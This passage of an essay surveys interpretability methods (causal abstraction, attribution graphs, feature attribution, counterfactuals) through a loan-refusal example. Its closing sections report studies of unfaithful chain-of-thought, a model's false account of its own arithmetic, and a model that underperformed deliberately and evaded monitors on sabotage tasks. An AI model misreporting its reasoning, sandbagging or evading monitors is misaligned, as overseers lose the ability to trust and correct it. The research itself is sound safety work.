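Here $L$ is the network, $H$ is the simpler algorithm, and $i$ is an intervention on the network. The map $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and $\omega$ translates interventions. The condition holds if intervening on the network and translating the result always gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm under it.

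The usual test is an interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it would have had on a different input. In a network, this is called activation patching. Geiger and colleagues use the example of an algorithm whose input is four digits, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, then outputs 1 if the two checks agree and 0 if they don't. On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first pair doesn't match and the second does, so the output is 0. If the result of the first check is replaced with its result on an input that starts with 1, 1, the checks agree and the output becomes 1.

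In a small network that implements this algorithm, two hidden units together represent the result of the first check, and their values are equal exactly when the first pair matches. Copying both units from a run on (1, 1) changes the network's answer as the algorithm predicts. Many successful swaps like this are stronger evidence than a single ablation, because they test what the units represent as well as whether they affect the answer. But as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under interventions does not by itself show where a network represents each variable. The map must also assign each variable a separate part of the network.

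Even strict tests of this kind can allow many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested two algorithms as explanations of this network. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The other checks separately for "only the first" and "only the second". Both algorithms matched the network perfectly under interchange interventions, and there were 159 ways to match them to it.

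They also searched in the other direction, starting with circuits, which are subsets of the network's neurons and connections. The network had only six hidden neurons, but they found 85 circuits in it that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

That number overstates the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by only one connection. An applicant would have little reason to care which neurons compared their debts with their income. But the two XOR algorithms do give different reasons for the same output. The median number of circuit interpretations also rose with the size of the network, from 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five.

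The number of valid explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on up to four tasks at once, possibly because the network had less spare capacity. Large language models learn far more than four tasks, so they may allow fewer explanations than their size suggests. No one can check this by listing all the circuits in such a model. But in a network larger than the multi-task one, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

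### Maps that do the work themselves

Causal abstraction faces a deeper problem if the map from network to algorithm can be any function at all. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network, given five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with all finite texts.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
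- Some activation at each layer can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to line up with the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption helps to explain the result. If an activation still determines the whole input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute from it whatever the algorithm would have computed at that point. The explanation then counts the map's output as something the network represents, and so attributes to the network a computation that the map performed.

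This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues studied a task in which a model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They used flexible maps to match an algorithm for this task to randomly initialised Pythia models, with 100% accuracy under interchange interventions, even though those models can't do the task. Philosophers had already encountered a similar difficulty. According to an early theory, a physical system runs a program if some mapping pairs the system's states with the program's. Critics replied that such mappings are too easy to find, so the theory would count almost anything as running almost any program.

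One response is to allow only linear maps, which roughly means that each variable must correspond to directions in activation space. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of a linear map rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while a flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. *Parasite Features* (2026) also found that even linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that the features together imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. More flexible maps made false pathways more likely, including one in which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether its verb was singular or plural.

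A better response is to require that the map work on new cases. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data. Sutter and colleagues trained a map that did well on new sentences with familiar names, but its accuracy was low on names it hadn't been trained on. The test cases must therefore differ from the training cases in a way that matters. For a lender's model, that could mean testing the map on applications from another country or on letters in a different style. Unlike the restriction to linear maps, this test requires no assumption about how the network stores information.

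### Neurons as the natural units

Unlike the dictionaries and maps that researchers build, neurons are part of the network itself, so they don't depend on a second network's size or seed. They would be the obvious units to use if people could understand them. Researchers turned to autoencoders largely because so many neurons seemed to mix unrelated things.

Cammarata argues that this evidence was misleading. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. By contrast, when Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata attributes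 many neurons' apparent mix of functions to how they develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

If these findings hold up, researchers will have much less freedom in choosing units. Cammarata trained image networks of different sizes and found that a small one might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. This resembles feature splitting, except that the level of detail here is a property of each network, whereas two researchers using autoencoders can find different levels of detail in the same network.

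Cammarata calls his essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis, and he notes that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. A neuron with one main job may also be active on a particular application because of a side job. Agreeing on the units also does not guarantee a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues used individual neurons as the units in their circuit search, and each circuit still had hundreds of interpretations on average. Even if the neurons in the lender's model were perfectly legible, someone would still have to establish which ones produced the refusal and what they computed together.

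### Several correct explanations

The third premise is that if several accounts fit equally well, none can be the explanation. Williams and colleagues deny that a network must have "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without treating one level as the real one. An account of a brain circuit treats a neuron's firing as a simple event, but that firing can itself be explained in terms of ion channels. On this pluralist view, the best decomposition is the one that gives people the understanding, predictions and control they need for their purpose. Feature splitting is then a fault only if one assumes that a single correct list of features exists.

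Pluralism is a good answer when accounts differ in their level of detail. "Late payments" and "late card payments" can both explain the same refusal, so the third premise is false as it stands. But pluralism does less to reconcile dictionaries A and B, which describe the same decision at a similar level of detail but differ on whether it depended on low income. A pluralist can correctly say that each describes the effect of a different intervention, but then "the model refused because of low income" is incomplete until someone says which dictionary they are using.

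That is a serious weakness when someone contests a decision. A lender could choose decomposition B and tell the applicant that removing low income made no difference, while the applicant's expert could choose A and show that it did. Both would be reporting real experiments. Advice to choose the decomposition that suits one's purpose doesn't help, because the two sides have opposing purposes. Whoever resolves the dispute needs a finding that doesn't depend on who ran the analysis.

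The lender could commit to one dictionary before any dispute arises. That would stop it from choosing a convenient one later, but the dictionary could still be misleading. A stronger safeguard is to report only reasons that remain the same across dictionaries with different seeds and sizes. Under that rule, if A and B were the only candidates, neither side could say whether the refusal depended on low income.

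Changing the application itself can help decide between dictionaries A and B. Suppose the same application with a higher income produces the activation (0, 1), so the score is 1 and the model accepts. Removing "low income" has exactly this effect under A but not under B, so A is the better guide to what the applicant wants to know. A regulator could ask for the same check on an "immigration" feature, by comparing the effect of ablating it with the effect of leaving the move from abroad out of the application. This works only for features that match something a person can edit. If a feature represented an evasive tone in the covering letter, changing only the tone would be much harder, and the choice between dictionaries might remain unresolved.

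## How much of a decision the features account for

Even if the lender, the applicant and the regulator agreed on one dictionary and careful tests supported its labels, running the model on the refused application would produce only a list of active features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found about a hundred active features per token, which would mean about 50,000 for a 500-token application. The list wouldn't show which features influenced which others, how they led to "refuse", or how much of the computation happened outside them.

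### From Dallas to Austin

Ameisen's team at Anthropic traces these connections with attribution graphs, one prompt at a time. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". The researchers wanted to know whether the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalls the capital of Texas, or has memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

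They began by building a substitute for part of the model. Each layer contains a block of neurons called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). A sparse autoencoder copies an activation, but a transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output, so it stands in for a step of the computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads the activations at one layer can contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. The predicted output at layer $\ell$ is

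$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ lists the feature values at layer $\ell'$ and the matrix $W$ turns them into contributions to layer $\ell$. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

The predictions are imperfect, so the researchers fitted the substitute to the Dallas prompt. They recorded how much each attention head in the original model drew from each token and fixed those amounts in the substitute, along with the factors that rescale activations between layers. They also added error terms equal to the difference between the transcoder's predictions and the real MLP outputs. The substitute then gives exactly the same answer as the model, but only because the error terms correct every mistake in the predictions.

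With those parts fixed, influence becomes simple arithmetic. The contribution of a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the value of the first feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The contributions add up to the later feature's total input. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has a value of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature. It contributes 2. If an error term contributes another 0.5 and nothing else does, a fifth of the input to "Texas" has no explanation.

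Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so the researchers pruned it. The graph's nodes are features, tokens, error terms and possible answers. For each node, the researchers calculated what share of its input comes from every other node. If the matrix $A$ holds these shares, $A^2$ gives the influence along two-step paths, $A^3$ along three-step paths, and so on. Adding these matrices together, including $A$, gives each node's total influence on the answer. Keeping the nodes responsible for about 80% of that influence typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 connections. The researchers then grouped features with similar roles by hand. The "Texas" group, for example, includes a feature for law and government in Texas, because only its link to the state matters here.

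In the finished diagram, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate others that promote the names of capitals. Both routes lead to features that promote "Austin". The "Dallas" features also connect directly to "Austin", so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised shortcut.

The diagram describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left those for naming a capital largely unchanged, and the model gave the capitals of other states. When they instead suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

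This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin gives no reason to expect the answer Sacramento. The researchers also chose the groups of features before measuring any effects. But the test is coarse. They pushed whole groups to negative values, which features never take on their own, and Ameisen and colleagues say they usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect.

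### Attention and missing features

Fixing the attention amounts makes the arithmetic possible but removes part of the explanation. If a story mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why attention heads copied from that word. They probably did so because it came after "Aunt". For the refused loan, a graph might trace "refuse" to the words about late payments but not show why the model drew on those words more than those about a hospital job. The study of harmful intent by Goel, Gurnee and colleagues later made some progress on this problem by identifying features that direct attention.

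The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a decision can depend on a feature being off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found "can't answer" features that are active by default and features for familiar names that suppress them. This helps explain why the model names a sport for Michael Jordan but declines to for "Michael Batkin", an unknown name. They found the suppressed features only by comparing the two prompts. Similarly, an application might fail because a "stable employment" feature stayed off, and a graph of that application alone would not include the feature.

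### How well the substitute matches the model

The error terms hide how closely the substitute matches the model, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran it without them. For an 18-layer research model, the substitute's most likely next token was the same as the model's on 50% of prompts. They tested only tokens that the model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which made the test harder than one on ordinary text. The substitute's normalised error in reproducing the MLP outputs was about 11.5% for this model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

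Ameisen and colleagues used two scores for individual graphs. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or tokens rather than error terms, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the answer. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the answer that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error term. If each node on a four-step path gets 90% of its input from features or tokens, the completeness score is 0.9, but the replacement score is only about 0.66 (0.9⁴). One of their published sample graphs scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement.

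Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They added that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Those figures date from March 2025. According to Neuronpedia, several groups have since implemented the method for open models such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 for two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026), a substitute for a 0.6-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time, though on a small set of task-specific prompts. In November 2026, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues reached 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement over 100 prompts on the larger Qwen3-8B (*Cross-Layer TopK*). Their features left about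 27% of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained, and the middle layers were the hardest to copy.

These numbers come from different models and prompts, so it is hard to measure progress by comparing them. But in the Qwen study, more than a third of the influence on an average answer still did not trace back to the prompt through features.

### The same answer by another route

A substitute can also give the right answer by a different mechanism from the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of transcoder on a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph had a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each strengthening the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it omits an interaction in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthen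 each other. If the original model has this interaction, the simpler graph misdescribes how the model works.

To check for such differences, the team made the same changes in the substitute model and the original. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew in later layers. Influence in the graph was still a useful guide to the effects of ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.72 for pairs of features.

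*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, tested the method on a case that other researchers had already explained: how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next number should be above 11. The earlier researchers had found neurons that promote numbers above the starting year and suppress those below it. Goodfire found relevant features with its transcoder, but the most influential one for the answer "18" promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year. It would promote 62 even if the war had started in 1790. Some of the difference may be because Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt, while the earlier study had combined many.

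*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) may help explain such mismatches. In the late layers of four Gemma models, 58% to 83% of feature activity came from features that each matched a single neuron. The other features varied more between training runs and did not match how the real MLP responds to small changes in its input. A substitute made from the most active neurons and a small trained correction predicted the model's outputs better than transcoders did, even though it copied the MLP outputs less accurately. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a substitute captures what matters to an answer. Transcoders did better with narrow concepts, since about 76% of the two-word phrases tested had a transcoder feature that responded to them, while almost none had a matching neuron.

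### Complete, minimal and readable

An explanation of an output is complete if it includes everything that affected the output, and minimal if it includes nothing that the output could do without. These goals can conflict. In the earlier example, the payments feature and the immigration feature were each enough for a refusal, so a minimal explanation can cite either one but not both. A lender could give a regulator the explanation that cites late payments and truthfully say that it is sufficient and contains nothing unnecessary. Only the complete explanation would show that the applicant's move from abroad would have led to a refusal even without the late payments.

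Completeness also makes an explanation harder to read. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one short prompt, which asked for an acronym, to four different sizes:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Even the graph with 27 nodes is a lot for a refused applicant to read, and a loan application is far longer than the prompt. The published diagrams are simpler, but Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of an answer the diagrams account for, because they often leave out parts that are necessary but "boring", such as features indicating that a prompt is about mathematics. Lindsey and colleagues say a trained reader usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, and longer to validate it.

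More detail does not always show why a model made a decision. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model which symptom to check in a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and it chose chest pain. The graph contained features for heart failure and for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. Checking for chest pain would help a doctor distinguish the two, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had chosen it for that reason.

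### The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit

Finding the smallest set of parts that can produce an output is also a hard computational problem. Even 55 nodes have about 36 quadrillion possible subsets. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of this search are intractable for networks made only of MLP layers. Unless some widely believed conjectures are false, no method can solve every case of these versions in a reasonable time as networks grow. For many versions, this is true even if an approximate answer is good enough. They also identified more modest searches that are tractable.

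An easier alternative to finding the smallest circuit is to remove nodes one at a time, keeping each removal only if the answer stays the same, until no single node can be removed without changing it. With 55 nodes, this takes at most 1,540 tests. The result may not be the smallest circuit, because removing two nodes together can preserve an answer that removing either one alone would change.

Worst-case results rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to work on every network, but they don't show that the networks people train are among the hard cases. Delivery companies plan good routes every day, although finding the shortest route is intractable in the same sense. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method whose computation grows roughly with the square of the number of places in the model that it examines. This is compatible with the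 worst-case results, because a fast method can find a useful circuit without guaranteeing that it is the smallest. A regulator could reasonably ask a lender for a circuit that passes stated tests, but not for proof that no smaller one exists.

### Interference weights

An attribution graph covers one application, but the lender's risk officer wants to know how the model treats all of them. Part of the strength of each connection between features comes from the model's weights and is the same for every input. But if the directions of features overlap, as they do under the superposition hypothesis, nearly every pair has some connection, including pairs that are never active together. The fixed part of the strength would then be an unreliable guide to how the model treats applications in general.

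In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson define interference weights as connections between interpretable parts that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Their model had one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They wrote out every direct connection between its tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million in total.

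In one example, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE", but the strongest direct connection from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model outweigh this connection, so it has only a small, harmful effect on the answer. Someone who read only the largest connections would misunderstand what the model does after "IN".

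Turner, Wu and Batson used two measures to find such connections. Effectiveness is how much a connection changes the model's output probabilities. Helpfulness is how much the model's prediction loss rises when they remove the connection, and it is negative if the loss falls. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a total of about 3.3. The most effective connections were nearly all helpful, but those in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

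Even after this pruning, a very small model still had tens of millions of connections to interpret. From a sample, the researchers estimated that about 2.4% of the connections, or 8 million, provide 90% of the total helpfulness, and that about 13.6%, or 45 million, provide 99%. They suspect that a better choice of units would give a sparser description, so these numbers may reflect the method as well as the model.

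To check the lender's model for discrimination, the risk officer would have to measure how the connection between an "immigration" feature and "refuse" affects decisions on real applications. A strong connection would not be enough to show discrimination, because other parts of the model might always outweigh it, and a weak connection would not rule discrimination out.

### The compression argument

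Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think that the trouble lies deeper than current methods. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through many weak connections.
2. Their abilities depend on terabytes of weights, while a person can work with an explanation of about a paragraph.
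3. A readable explanation must therefore leave out nearly everything. If a paragraph were enough, a far smaller model would probably do the same job.
4. Much of what it leaves out deals with rare cases that no simple rule covers.
5. Risks often arise in rare cases, so a readable explanation is likely to miss what matters most for safety.

A complex system need not be explained through its smallest parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that meteorologists do not trace every molecule. Williams and colleagues reply that mechanistic explanation need not be reductionist, since the parts of a mechanism can be large-scale patterns. A weather front is one such part. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns across many neurons, so they object to only one way of looking inside a model.

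Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds to the related claim that faithful explanations of complex systems must become too complex to use. He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to explain. This is a good reason to keep trying, but full access to a network does not guarantee a short explanation of it, and Potts accepts that current approaches may not be good enough.

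The contrast between terabytes and a paragraph is more convincing for a whole model than for one decision. An explanation of the refused loan has to cover only the parts of the model that affected the refusal. Some parts can also be described briefly, such as the curve detector, whose 50,000 parameters can be summarized in a few sentences. But Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding was how complex the mechanisms were, even for simple prompts.

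The claim about rare cases has the best support. In the one-layer model, going from 90% to 99% of the total helpfulness required more than five times as many connections. So an explanation of a model's usual behaviour may be far shorter than one that also covers its exceptions. This is a serious problem for the risk officer, who needs to anticipate applications that nobody has seen yet. It should matter less to an applicant with an unusual case, because an attribution graph starts from that applicant's own application.

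The tools also tend to work worst on unusual inputs, because researchers train transcoders mostly on ordinary text. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. The error terms made that failure obvious, but a graph can also show no problem because it has missed one. Lindsey and colleagues warn that if their method found no problem, that would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

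## Explaining decisions from behaviour alone

Someone who can only submit applications to the lender's model and read its answers can't label or trace the features inside it. They can still learn a good deal about the refusal. They can look for changes to the application that would reverse the decision, score the influence of each input variable, run experiments on thousands of applications, or ask the model for its reasons.

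### The smallest change that reverses a decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different outcome, such as "you would have got the loan if your debts had been 9,000". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, discuss three uses for such explanations: to understand a decision, to contest it and to alter future ones. If $f$ is the model and $x$ the application, the explanation is the altered application $x'$ that solves

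$$\min_{x'}\ d(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') = \text{approve}$$

where $d$ measures the size of the change.

Anyone with access to the model can check the answer by running the altered application, several times if the model's output is partly random. If the model approves it, the refusal depended on the detail that was changed. This check doesn't require trusting a label or an approximate copy of the network.

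The smallest change depends on $d$. Suppose the model would also approve the applicant at an income of 38,000. Measured in money, owing 5,000 less is a smaller change than earning 6,000 more. But if incomes typically differ by 12,000 between applicants and debts by only 4,000, the income change is smaller relative to those differences, at 0.5 times the typical difference compared with 1.25 for the debt change. Two lenders could therefore give different but true explanations of the same refusal. This problem is similar to that of rival dictionaries but milder, because a lender can report both changes without contradiction. If the model reads text, the smallest change that reverses its decision might be to a comma, and an explanation citing that change would be true but wouldn't help the applicant.

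A counterfactual also leaves out any influence that doesn't have to change to reverse the decision. Suppose the model accepts debts of up to 14,000 for people born in the country but only 9,000 for people who moved there. Telling a rejected applicant who moved there "You would have got the loan with debts of 9,000" is then correct, but it doesn't reveal the difference between the two limits, which is what the regulator wants to know. To find that out, someone has to rerun the application without the move from abroad and with the same debts.

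### Scores for input variables

Other methods score each input variable, which researchers in this area call a "feature", by its influence on the output. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, are both complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and a baseline, such as its average output. Linearity means that if one model's output is the sum of two others', its scores are the sums of their scores.

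In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such scores can reveal nothing about how a model responds to small changes in a variable. Pick any score $\varphi$ for variable $j$, and any pattern of behaviour $g$ near the application $x$. If the class of possible models is rich enough, it contains a model $f$ for which every complete and linear method $\Phi$ gives

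$$\Phi(f, \mu, x)_j = \varphi, \qquad f(x') = g(x'_j) \ \text{ whenever } |x_j - x'_j| \le \delta_j$$

Here $\mu$ is the set of inputs used for comparison, and $\delta_j$ sets how close counts as near. A model that rewards extra income and one that penalises it can therefore have the same score.

An invented example with a single input variable shows why. The table gives two models' approval scores for four applicants.

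| Income | 31,000 | 32,000 | 33,000 | 60,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

For the applicant who earns 32,000, both models give 0.3, which is 0.1 below average. Income is the only variable, so completeness requires its score to equal the whole difference, −0.1, in both cases. But earning 1,000 more would help this applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that a test based on the scores alone can't identify the model any better than guessing would.

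The theorem depends on the range of models allowed. If the lender's model were known to be linear, the score would equal a weight times the difference between this income and the average income, and its sign would show whether extra income helps. Neural networks can represent a much wider range of functions. Still, the theorem shows only that misleading cases exist, not how common they are in trained networks. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related failure for much simpler functions, in which a single group of variables is correlated, and finds that scoring variables in groups can avoid it.

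The scores show how a method divides up the gap between this applicant and the average one, which may interest the risk officer. Anyone who can run the model can find out whether another 1,000 of income would help by running it with the higher income, but the score "income: −0.1" does not show whether it would.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Asking a model to explain its decision is the easiest way to get an account based on behaviour alone. In one case, researchers could compare such a self-explanation closely with the model's computation.

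Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. They recorded each feature's value on 10,000 sums, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, to learn what it responded to. The attribution graph had two parallel paths. On the approximate path, a feature for adding something near 57 fed into one for adding numbers near 36 and 60, which fed into one for sums near 92. On the other path, a feature for numbers ending in 9 fed into one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. That fed into one for sums ending in 5, and the nearest such number to 92 is 95.

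The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens. Neither path contains such a step. They traced the answer in that conversation, as well as for the sum alone, and found the same features.

An experiment on another prompt supports Lindsey and colleagues' reading of the last-digit path. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to work out the year of publication, 1995. When they replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. The evidence that both paths exist is therefore good, but it is weaker for the claim that the model does not carry the 1, because attribution graphs miss part of the computation.

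If the graph is right, the model's statement is false as an explanation, because it describes a different process from the one the model used to get 95. It is still a correct justification, since the steps are valid and a teacher could use them to show that 95 is right. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do them by a separate process.

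One could defend the statement as a loose description, since any correct method has to allow for ones digits that add up to more than 9. But the two methods can fail on different problems. Someone who carries may be off by ten because they forgot a carry, but they can't make that mistake on 31 + 54, which doesn't require one. A model that combines a rough sum with a last digit could still answer 95 if its rough sum were 91 instead of 85.

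The false explanation does little harm in this case, because anyone can check the arithmetic without trusting the model. But if a loan applicant receives the explanation "Your debts are too high for your income", no calculation proves that the lender should refuse them, so the applicant has to take the explanation partly as evidence of what the model did.

### Influences that stated reasoning leaves out

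Many models now write out a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can help produce the answer, unlike the remark about carrying, which came afterwards. Researchers test whether the chain of thought mentions what drove the answer by planting an influence and measuring its effect.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. In one test, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions in which the right answer was always option A. In another, the prompt suggested a particular answer. Both made the models more likely to choose the favoured option, and suggesting a wrong answer lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The written reasoning often supported the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern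 or the suggestion.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one option, and kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

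A model's reasoning can also acknowledge influences that its answer omits, and a loan applicant would normally see only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two in open-weight reasoning models that had followed misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged the hint, the answer did not. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figure was over 90%. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint had influenced the model, neither text acknowledged it. Chen's team found far higher rates of omission, but the two studies used different models and hints, so the difference does not measure progress.

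These experiments show that a model's stated reasoning often omits something that affected the decision, but the reasons it does state may still have affected it too. A model may follow a hint and also be influenced by the argument it writes down, just as the lender's model may respond both to debts and to a move from abroad.

### Newer models are harder to monitor

Developers also use stated reasoning to catch models doing something harmful, usually by having a second model read the first model's reasoning and actions. Monitorability, the extent to which such monitors can catch harmful behaviour in a given system, seems to be falling.

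In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* argued that a model with little control over its reasoning will find it hard to hide anything there. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra controls its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text, and it found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

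Other developers have noticed the same trend. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite similar concerns from Anthropic, particularly about its most powerful Mythos-class models. They also quote Google DeepMind's statement that Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, although its reasoning remains legible and informative. On 2 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, drawing on its own pre-release testing, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

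Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied two factors that may affect monitorability. One is how well a model can solve problems without writing any reasoning, which improves as models get better at predicting text and with some architecture changes. The other is how well a model can control what it writes, which can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on model-generated text. Both are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but the team expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

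The decline may not be inevitable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training specifically for monitorability made a model easier to monitor, and links the gains to more faithful reasoning. It also separates three ways in which monitoring can fail: the relevant information is missing from the reasoning, which no improvement in the monitor can fix; the information is there but illegible; or it is clear and the monitor still gets it wrong. It is still unknown whether the gains would survive further training or hold for a model that tries to evade its monitors.

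Most of this research concerns agents on long tasks, where a model may need to write things down to succeed. A loan decision is a short task. If a model can refuse an application without writing out any reasoning, the reasoning it does write may have contributed nothing. The lender can test this by editing the reasoning before the model answers, for example by changing the debts it mentions from 14,000 to 2,000. If the model still refuses, its decision probably didn't depend on that part of the reasoning.

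### Predicting behaviour from self-explanations

An explanation that omits things may still be useful if it helps someone anticipate what the model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted what it would say about a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The similar cases came from real datasets and differed in at most two variables. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

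$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

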